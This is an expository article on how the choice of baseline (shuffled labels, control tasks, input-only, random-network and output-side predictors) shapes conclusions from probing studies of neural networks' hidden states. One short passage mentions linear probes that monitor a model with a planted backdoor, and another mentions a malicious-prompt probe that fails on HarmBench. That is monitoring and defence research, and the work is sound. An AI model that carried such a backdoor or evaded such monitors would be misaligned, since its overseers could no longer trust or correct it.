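# How the choice of nuisance baselines decides the outcome of probing studies

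## Probes, scores and nuisance information

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A researcher runs the network on many examples, records the vectors of numbers it computes internally, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of each example from those vectors. The property may be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or it may concern the network's own behaviour, such as whether its next answer will be correct. Researchers commonly take a high probe score as evidence that the network represents the property.

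A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) supposes a result of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. The answer depends on the baseline, which is the score that researchers compare it with. They can obtain this second score from other features, other labels or another network. Several kinds of baseline are in common use, and a probe can score well above one but only match another, so the choice of baseline can decide what a study concludes.

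### Hidden states and layers

Most recent probing studies concern transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and token position. A model with 48 layers produces 4,800 hidden states for a text of 100 tokens, so a researcher has to decide which to probe, or whether to average over positions.

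*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, describes how each layer adds to a token's vector. Attention adds information from other token positions, then a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately and adds the result. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state at layer 20 equals the token's initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Traces of the original word can therefore persist deep into the network even if no layer has done anything useful with that word.

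### Building a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a typical case. They ran ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, on 39,832 English sentences and paired each word's hidden state with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They trained probes on these pairs and scored them on sentences held out from training. Training changed only the probes' parameters and left ELMo frozen.

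Their simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(A*h* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, A is a matrix of learned weights and *b* contains a learned constant for each tag. The softmax function turns the 45 numbers into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate step and computes softmax(W₂ *g*(W₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra step lets the probe pick up combinations of features that a linear probe misses, but also gives it more capacity to memorize.

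Some studies do not use this kind of fitting. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looks for signs that a language model's attempt at a problem is correct. Its probe is a single direction, the average hidden state of passing attempts minus the average hidden state of failing ones, and the score of a new attempt is its projection onto that direction. The follow-up experiments keep all attempts at the same problem together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, information that identifies a problem from the training data could improve the probe's test results. The study also reports the best result across layers without confirming the choice of layer on separate held-out data, which can make the reported result somewhat optimistic.

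### Accuracy, AUROC, R² and partial correlation

Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe labels correctly. It is simple to understand, but people can easily overrate it when one label dominates. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to detect named entities, such as people and places. It reached 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most frequent label would have reached 86.1%.

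AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged.

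R² applies when the property is a quantity instead of a category. It is the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses R² for the confidence a model states in words. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while hidden states at a single layer and position explained 38%.

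Partial correlation measures how closely two variables move together after the analyst removes from each what a set of control variables predicts. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares a probe's output with GPT-2's error on each token. The correlation is 0.514, but it falls to 0.289 after controlling for the model's confidence in its top prediction and the length of the hidden-state vector. The probe's output therefore carries some information about errors that the two controls don't, but much less than the uncontrolled correlation suggests.

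### Why a high score is ambiguous

A nuisance variable predicts the property a study wants to detect but is not that property. Common examples are text length and question difficulty. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a small construction to show why a probe's score cannot show whether its output depends on such a variable. The target is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and the nuisance is defined the same way for praise of the food. One probe outputs the target exactly, and another outputs the target plus half the nuisance. The second probe gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 to every other review. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though the second probe's output changes when only the praise for the food changes.

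Klein found the same thing in real probes. When the opinions on food and service agreed in nine out of ten training reviews, the best probes on one model had statistically equivalent AUROCs, but edits that reversed only the opinion of the food affected their scores very differently. These edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service.

Held-out data do not remove this problem if they contain the same nuisance information as the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious prompts scored 99.6% on held-out prompts of the kind it was trained on, but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

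Four explanations compete with the claim that a network has worked out the property for itself.

The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. If a hidden state identifies the word, a large enough probe can memorize a table from words to labels, which will also work on new sentences containing the same words. Hewitt and Liang tested for this by assigning every word an arbitrary tag. A probe with one hidden layer predicted 92.8% of these tags and 97.3% of the real ones, so memorization could explain nearly all of its accuracy on the real tags. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

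The property a probe predicts may be obvious from the input. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicts with 98.2% accuracy whether a question falls before or after a model's training cutoff. Simple features of the question's text reach 94.0% to 95.2%, mostly because the question mentions a year. The paper treats the probe's result as a check that the cue works and draws no conclusion from it about the model's internals.

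The architecture may pass the property along without any training. A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different vectors, and in a transformer, the residual connections also carry the token's initial vector forward. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information from randomized networks. A good score on a trained network may therefore have little to do with what the network learned.

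A probe may predict a property that the model's output already reveals. Two studies from 2026 reported probes with almost the same AUROC, but only one probe beat its output-based baseline by a wide margin. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its tokens gave 0.515, barely above chance. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems with an AUROC of about 0.76, but a predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty reached 0.727, and the study could not statistically distinguish the two on 135 families of problems. The first result can reasonably be read as evidence that hidden states carry a signal that token confidence misses,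 while the second gives much weaker grounds for that reading.

| Explanation of the high score | Baseline meant to test it |
|---|---|
| The probe learned the task | Shuffled-label control or control task: the same hidden states with random labels |
| The property is obvious from the input | Input-only baseline: a predictor that sees the text, or summaries of it, and no hidden states |
| The architecture passes the property along | Random-network baseline: the same probe on a network with wholly or partly random weights |
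| The output already displays the property | Output-side baseline: a predictor that sees the answer, token probabilities or confidence |

Beating one of these baselines does not rule out the explanations that the others test. The physics probe scored 0.11 higher than a classifier based on word frequencies, a clear margin, but only 0.033 higher than the uncertainty predictor. If the study had stopped at word frequencies, as probing studies commonly do according to the paper, it could have reported an unqualified success.

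### Decodable, computed and used

Papers on probing often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a probe can decode a property from the hidden state, that the network computed the property, and that the network uses it.

Decodability is the most modest of them. A property is decodable if a probe of a stated kind predicts it from hidden states on new data through more than memorization or lucky guessing. Stating the kind of probe matters most when the probe fails. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that the failure of a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The property may be present at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

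A network has computed a property if its learned processing inferred the property, or at least made it easier to read than it was in the input. A hidden state contains no more information about a property than the full input does, so the network cannot have created that information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer on lists of moves and probed it for the state of the board. Garg built a predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, and it labels 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black, white or empty reaches 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reaches 99%, against 81% for the predictor without flips, which is good evidence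 that the network has computed the effect of flips.

It can also be unclear which stage of training produced the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. For their simplest model, the probe's accuracy was 83.7% when the model started from pretrained word vectors and 60.1% when it started from random ones. Much of the decodable tense information had therefore come from the training that produced the word vectors.

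Baselines are relevant to the first two claims, but they provide little evidence about whether the network uses the information, because a probe is a separate model and its training does not depend on what the network does next with the hidden state. Ravichander and colleagues illustrated this by training models on pairs of sentences that were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, yet probes on one of these models still recovered it with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes on a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data reached 82.9%.

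To get evidence that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They repeatedly fitted linear probes for a property and removed the directions the probes found from the hidden states. A probe identified where phrases ended with 83.1% accuracy, against 58.5% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.3%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so the number of directions removed explains only part of the damage.

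Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour does not prove that a network ignores a property, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. A direction that does affect behaviour may also contain features with very different roles. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a truth probe on Gemma 2 into smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

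Some applications of probes do not require evidence that the model uses the information being probed. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. Such a monitor has to give a reliable warning, and it can do so whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Its designers would still want to know whether a classifier given only the prompt does equally well.

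## What question each baseline answers

If the designers of such a monitor plan to run either it or a prompt classifier, but not both, they need to know which scores higher. If they could run both, they need to know whether the classifier improves when it also receives the hidden states. A probe can score below the classifier and still improve it, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same data without either being wrong. Replacing the prompt classifier with another baseline, such as a random network, changes the question again.

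### Subtracting a baseline or adding to it

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, express the two comparisons as formulas. Let H be the hidden state, B the features that the baseline uses, and Perf(X) the held-out score of a probe that receives X. The common practice, which they call baselined probing, is to subtract one score from the other:

Perf(H) − Perf(B)

Their alternative, conditional probing, joins the baseline features and the hidden state into one longer vector, [B;H], and measures how much better a probe does with that vector than with the baseline features alone:

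Perf([B;H]) − Perf(B)

The result is the gain over the baseline.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can give a very different result from measuring the gain when the hidden state is added to the baseline. Suppose that word identity explains 70% of a target's variance and the surrounding sentence independently explains the other 30%. The baseline features identify the word, while the hidden state contains only the sentence's contribution. Subtraction gives 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which looks like a failed probe, but the gain is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, which looks like a success. Subtraction is the better measure for deciding whether the hidden state can replace the baseline, and the gain is better for finding out whether the network has encoded anything from context.

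The definitions in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) show when the formulas agree. They divide the information two predictors carry about a target into what both carry, what only one carries, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. Subtraction gives the information unique to the hidden state minus the information unique to the baseline. The gain gives the information unique to the hidden state plus any synergy. The two are therefore equal only if the baseline holds nothing that the hidden state lacks and there is no synergy. Synergy arises, for example, when the baseline holds one coin toss, the hidden state holds another, and the target is whether they match. Neither toss alone carries information about the target, but together they determine it. Subtraction therefore gives zero, while a probe that can combine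 the tosses recovers the target fully.

When Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, for parts of speech, the two formulas gave different trends across layers. Their baseline was the network's own word vectors, before any layer had added context. From layer 4 to layer 12, the subtracted score falls by a fifth, from 0.219 to 0.175 bits, while the gain barely changes, from 0.226 to 0.219. The drop in the subtracted score suggests that the network gradually discards part-of-speech information, but most of what it discards was already in the word vectors. For named entities and sentiment, both formulas gave the same trend.

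Recent studies still differ in which quantity they use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* accepts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it is more accurate than both the majority guess and a text classifier, and reports the probe's lead over the stronger of the two. This strict rule can miss information that a hidden state has gained from processing if the state has also lost some surface detail.

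*Confidence Without Cause* reports both the physics probe's lead of 0.033 over the uncertainty predictor and a gain of 0.067 from adding hidden states to a model that combined the other predictors, which raised that model's AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The gain is about twice the lead, partly because it is measured from a weaker baseline. The combined model scored below the uncertainty predictor's 0.727, and measured from 0.727 the gain would be only 0.045. Neither the lead nor the gain is statistically distinguishable from zero, so neither establishes that the hidden states add anything.

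### Usable information

The results for RoBERTa are in bits because Hewitt and colleagues measured V-information, also called usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced it to account for the limited abilities of whoever uses the information. Their definition begins with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor *f* assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/4 costs two. Let L(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting the label Y from X, and L(Y) the lowest it can achieve without X. The V-information from X to Y is then

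I_V(X → Y) = L(Y) − L(Y | X)

If there are four equally likely labels, L(Y) is two bits. If the best linear probe can always narrow them down to two equally likely ones, L(Y | H) is one bit, so the hidden state holds one bit of linearly usable information.

Xu and colleagues use encryption to show how usable information differs from information in the ordinary theory. An encrypted message and its plain text reveal the same amount about the message's topic to a reader with unlimited computing power. An ordinary text classifier can extract almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted version, so decrypting the message creates usable information. A network can do something similar by making a property that is hard to read from the text readable by a linear probe.

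Familiar scores are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable gives about another. If V contains linear predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so both of Hewitt and colleagues' formulas also work with R². With log loss as the score, subtraction estimates the difference between two amounts of V-information, and the gain estimates conditional V-information, L(Y | B) − L(Y | B, H).

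The choice of V affects the answer as much as the choice of B does. In the coin example, a linear probe would find no gain, because it cannot detect whether two tosses match. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Two studies with the same baseline may still disagree if only one of them limits itself to linear probes.

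### What would be left for a perfect probe to measure

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated probing as estimating the mutual information between hidden states and labels, which is what a probe with no limits would measure. A probe's log loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hidden state is known, plus an error from the probe's imperfect fit. A better probe has a smaller error, so they advised researchers to use the strongest probe they can train. This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's advice to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing.

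Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality, which says that no calculation on a variable can increase what it reveals about something else. If S is the sentence and H the hidden states that a network computes from it, then

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; S)

Pimentel and colleagues add that BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different vectors, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In principle, someone could therefore recover the sentence from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does. Researchers know this before running any experiment. The argument doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also applies to a random network that keeps sentences distinct.

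"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also proposes a baseline called a control function, which removes information from the hidden state, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word, whatever the sentence. If *c* is the control function, the gain is I(Y; H) − I(Y; *c*(H)). Since *c*(H) is computed from H, the hidden state contains all the information in the baseline, so subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same result for a perfect probe. In the fixed-vector example, that result is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's label once the word is known, which is a property of the language and not of the network.

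Real probes behave differently, as their experiment on multilingual BERT showed. They estimated BERT's gain over two controls in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. One control used pretrained fastText word vectors, and the other learned a vector for each word during probe training. Both identify only which word is present, so in theory they hold the same information, and BERT cannot hold less. In Turkish, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.03 bits with no representation, 0.36 with BERT, 0.23 with fastText and 0.88 with the learned vectors. BERT was 0.13 bits worse than fastText and 0.52 bits better than the learned vectors. Across the eleven languages, it beat fastText in only five but beat the learned vectors in all of them. The result depended on the baseline because probes with limited data could learn more easily from one than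 from the other.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that random labels and random representations are nearly equivalent controls. Their proof assumes that the randomization is perfect and that the probes fit equally well. It does not cover a control function that leaves word identity intact, which measures a different quantity. Their evidence is also weaker than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the two controls' rankings correlated at only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss gave similarly low correlations, but rankings this weakly related would often favour different probes.

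Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing should concentrate on ease of extraction, meaning how readily a user of the hidden states could get at the information. They left open how to measure it, and researchers have tried several ways:

- V-information restricts the kind of predictor. Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument, but conclude from it that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information at all.
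- Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, restrict the amount of training data. Under their measure, processing can add information, and a hidden state can even have a negative value. BERT's large vectors made predictions worse when there was very little data, because the probe overfitted.
- Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, including the cost of describing the probe. Moving from layer 0 to layer 1 raised a probe's part-of-speech accuracy only from 93.7% to 97.5%, but nearly halved the description, from 163 to 85 kilobits.
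- Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, give the probe the same form as a component of the network, to estimate what that component could extract. A probe built like an attention head could recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two related models.

These measures have different units and can rank the same hidden states differently. A claim that one layer holds "more information" than another is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor and the data available to that predictor.

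### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In October 2026, Garg put the data-processing inequality to practical use. If no probe can extract more than the full input contains, then the best possible prediction from the input sets a ceiling on the probe's score. The method also needs a floor, which is the best R² that anyone could achieve from a restricted set of inputs that the researcher names. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's score becomes a share of it:

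U = (R²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the hidden state predicts only as well as the restricted inputs, and 1 when it allows the best possible prediction. If a probe scores below the floor, U is negative.

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect and should give more weight to the more reliable ones. Small transformers had to estimate the overall effect from each study's reported effect and sampling variance, which reflects the noise from a limited sample. They did not receive the heterogeneity, which is how much the true effect varies between studies. The correct weight for a study is 1/(sampling variance + heterogeneity), so a model has to infer the heterogeneity from the spread of the reported effects.

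The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. Garg set the floor using the sampling variances alone and the ceiling using both the variances and the reported effects. Garg could compute both exactly because the simulation's equations are known. Garg then moved the models from data in which heterogeneity was usually the main source of uncertainty to data in which sampling noise was. The results for the largest model were as follows.

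| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The input had become less informative, but the hidden states still held about the same share of what anyone could infer from it, so the drop in the raw score doesn't mean that the representation got much worse. Headroom can shrink because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input stops revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here, most of the change came from the lower ceiling.

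With linear probes, the gain from adding hidden states to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom that Garg estimated with linear predictors fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 0.95. Conditional probing measures only the gain, so it would not have shown that this share was stable.

That 0.95 is higher than the 0.78 in the table mainly because the linear estimate of the ceiling on the original data was 0.63, well below the exact value of 0.82. Garg warns that underestimating the ceiling inflates U, and researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling outside simulations. Small headroom is also a problem because a difference of a few points then changes U a lot, as happened with some of the published probes Garg re-analysed.

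U can also stay stable while the network's performance worsens. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold under the shift. It went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the minimum error, which is that of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity. Some of that relative increase may reflect the difficulty of inferring heterogeneity from the shifted data, but the probe does not measure how well the network used what it had inferred.

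The method can also show that two results are similar when their raw scores differ. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much each gene's activity varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurements, already gave 0.60 on the first dataset but 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

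### One hidden state and four baselines

In a constructed example, a target's variance splits into four independent parts: word identity accounts for 0.20, other summaries of the input for 0.10, something the model computes for 0.25, and unpredictable noise for 0.45. The hidden state holds everything except the noise, so a probe reaches an R² of 0.55.

| Baseline | Its R² | Gain | Question that the gain answers |
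|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0.55 | Can a probe predict the target at all on new data? |
| Random network that passes on word identity | 0.20 | 0.35 | Does the trained network's state hold more than the architecture passes along? |
| All input summaries, including word identity | 0.30 | 0.25 | Does the state hold more than these simple features of the text? |
| Outputs that reveal all three predictable parts | 0.55 | 0 | Do hidden states help someone who already sees the outputs? |

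Four studies could each report one of these four gains and all be correct, as long as none presented its gain as the answer to another study's question. For instance, 0.10 of the 0.35 gain comes from input summaries that the random network happened to lose, so the 0.35 does not measure what the model computed.

In this example subtraction and the gain agree, because the hidden state contains all the information in each baseline. Suppose instead that the network discards word identity but still keeps all of the computed part. The probe's R² drops to 0.35 and its lead over the input summaries shrinks to 0.05, while the gain remains 0.25. Garg's U, with a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.55, falls from 1 to 0.2. Garg's conditional version of U, which divides the gain by the headroom, stays at 1.

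The zero in the last row means that the hidden state adds no predictive power beyond the outputs, which would be true whether or not the state contained the computed part. Suppose another hidden state holds word identity and the other input summaries but lacks the computed part. Its R² would be 0.30, and its gain over the outputs would also be zero. The gain over input summaries does distinguish the two states, since it is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. For a monitor that already has access to the outputs, a gain of zero is a good reason to leave the hidden states out. It is not evidence that the state lacks the computed part, because that part can also be recovered from the outputs, so adjusting for them removes the signal under study, a mistake known as over-control.

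## Shuffled labels and control tasks

In the constructed example, shuffled labels gave an R² of zero, so the gain over them equaled the probe's full score. Random labels make a more demanding baseline when they follow a pattern that a probe can learn. Researchers use both kinds of random label, which are easy to confuse.

For a shuffled-label control, a researcher permutes the labels across examples and trains the same probe on the shuffled data. In a part-of-speech study, one occurrence of "run" might get the label "adverb" and the next one "preposition". The permutation keeps each label's frequency but breaks every connection between labels and hidden states. On new data, a probe can beat chance only by luck or through a flaw in the procedure.

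In a control task, each distinct word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "run" is labeled an adverb in one sentence, it is labeled an adverb in every sentence, so a probe can memorize the label and apply it to new sentences. A high score therefore shows that the probe can memorize, whereas with shuffled labels it suggests an error.

### Hewitt and Liang's experiments

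Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to accompany two linguistic tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word type a random tag, drawing common tags more often so that the tag frequencies resembled the real ones. The second linguistic task was to find each word's parent in the sentence's syntax tree. Because the possible answers depend on the sentence's length, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules instead of a fixed answer. The rules were to always choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. A probe that memorized perfectly would be correct on every word that appeared in the training data and would have to guess the rest.

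They trained three kinds of probe on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers. For the syntax task, the simplest probe was bilinear, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. All numbers are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real parents | Control parents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
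| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the extra capacity mainly helps the probe memorize. On syntax, it raises the real-task score by 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may be the better choice for syntax despite its low selectivity, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some syntactic information.

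Much of the probe's capacity was unnecessary for tagging. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on control tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, but on real tags only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not help. At a typical setting, it reduced the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

Comparing ELMo's first and second layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their ranking. Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from the first layer, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate there, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps with tagging even if that layer does not represent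 parts of speech any better.

Nearly all of the reversal comes from the control task. Between the first layer and the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on control tags. The second layer is more selective because words are harder to identify from it, which doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. The result does undermine the claim that the first layer represents them better, since its lead of 0.6 points could easily come from word identity. The evidence from syntax is mixed. The probe with one hidden layer is more selective on the second layer (1.4 against −1.0), but the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on the first (6.7 against 6.2). The paper's text nevertheless describes the pattern as consistent across all probes.

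### What selectivity measures

Splitting a probe's log loss into remaining uncertainty and fitting error, written *e* below, makes it possible to compare the two controls exactly. Suppose that real and random labels are equally varied and that the hidden state reveals the word. With shuffled labels, the hidden state removes none of the uncertainty, so

loss on shuffled labels − loss on real labels = I(Y; H) + *e*(shuffled) − *e*(real)

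In a control task the word determines the label, so the hidden state removes all of the uncertainty. If R is the uncertainty about the real label that remains given the hidden state, then

loss on control task − loss on real task = *e*(control) − *e*(real) − R

The difference for shuffled labels includes the information that the hidden state carries about the property. The difference for a control task is selectivity measured in bits, and it is positive only if the probe fits the arbitrary labels worse than the real ones. A perfect probe would never have positive selectivity, no matter how much grammatical information the hidden states contained.

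Zhu and Rudzicz derived the formula with I(Y; H) for control tasks by assuming that control labels are independent of the hidden states. This assumption holds for shuffled labels but not for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, so Zhu and Rudzicz's proof that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent does not cover those tasks.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalizing memorization at all. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for unknown words. They ask why researchers should prefer probes that are bad at memorizing, given that people also learn words by memorizing them.

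Hewitt and Liang would answer that a probe with spare capacity can make distinctions of its own. Their probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural names, while their linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the larger probe combined two separate cues, one for plurals and one for names. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler one would mislead researchers more often. That is a good reason to use the larger probe to estimate how much information is present, but overall accuracy cannot show whether ELMo or the probe combined the cues.

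*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) replaced the separate classifier with a trained prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input of the language model GPT-2. The predicted tag was read from the model's own output. This method was the most accurate on real tags, but it also scored 74.48% on control tags.

| Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
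|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Selectivity makes prompting look like the method most prone to learning the task by itself, but tests on GPT-2 with random weights make it look the least prone, because it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the random-weights result and conclude that the control task would have ranked the methods wrongly. They point out that control accuracy also falls for all three methods when the weights are random, which could not happen if it depended only on the probe's capacity.

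This is a strong argument against treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang invite that reading when they write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself", but elsewhere they stress that accuracy depends on the probe and the hidden states together. The argument that prompting learns the least is weaker. A prefix works through the network's own processing, and a network with random weights may compute nothing the prefix can use. Its failure on a random network does not show how much it could memorize with the help of a trained one.

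### Description length as an alternative

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* avoids the search for a suitably limited probe by counting the effort of learning as part of the score. One of its two methods, the online code, imagines a sender who transmits the labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived. If *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total is

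description length = *t*₁ log₂ K + the sum of each probe's log loss on the block that follows its training data

If a probe can learn the rule from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to encode. Arbitrary labels keep taking many bits for longer, because the probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's label. The other method, the variational code, directly measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe's weights. It gave the following results for ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers, where layer 0 holds the word vectors.

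| Layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control tags | Kilobits for real tags | Kilobits for control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but it needs 64% more bits to encode the arbitrary tags. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags for eight of the sizes, but description length was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Description length was also more stable than accuracy when only the random seed changed. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one seed and less accurate with another, but the order of the two layers' description lengths did not change.

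Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, as accuracy does, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. But the gap in description length between control and real tags is 385 kilobits at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2, so subtracting the control would put layer 2 first. In this comparison, subtracting the control affects the ranking more than the choice between accuracy and description length.

### Why a near-chance shuffled score is weak evidence

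Selectivity, description length and shuffled labels cannot show that a probe detects the intended property rather than a nuisance variable that is just as easy to learn, although researchers sometimes report shuffled-label results as if they could.

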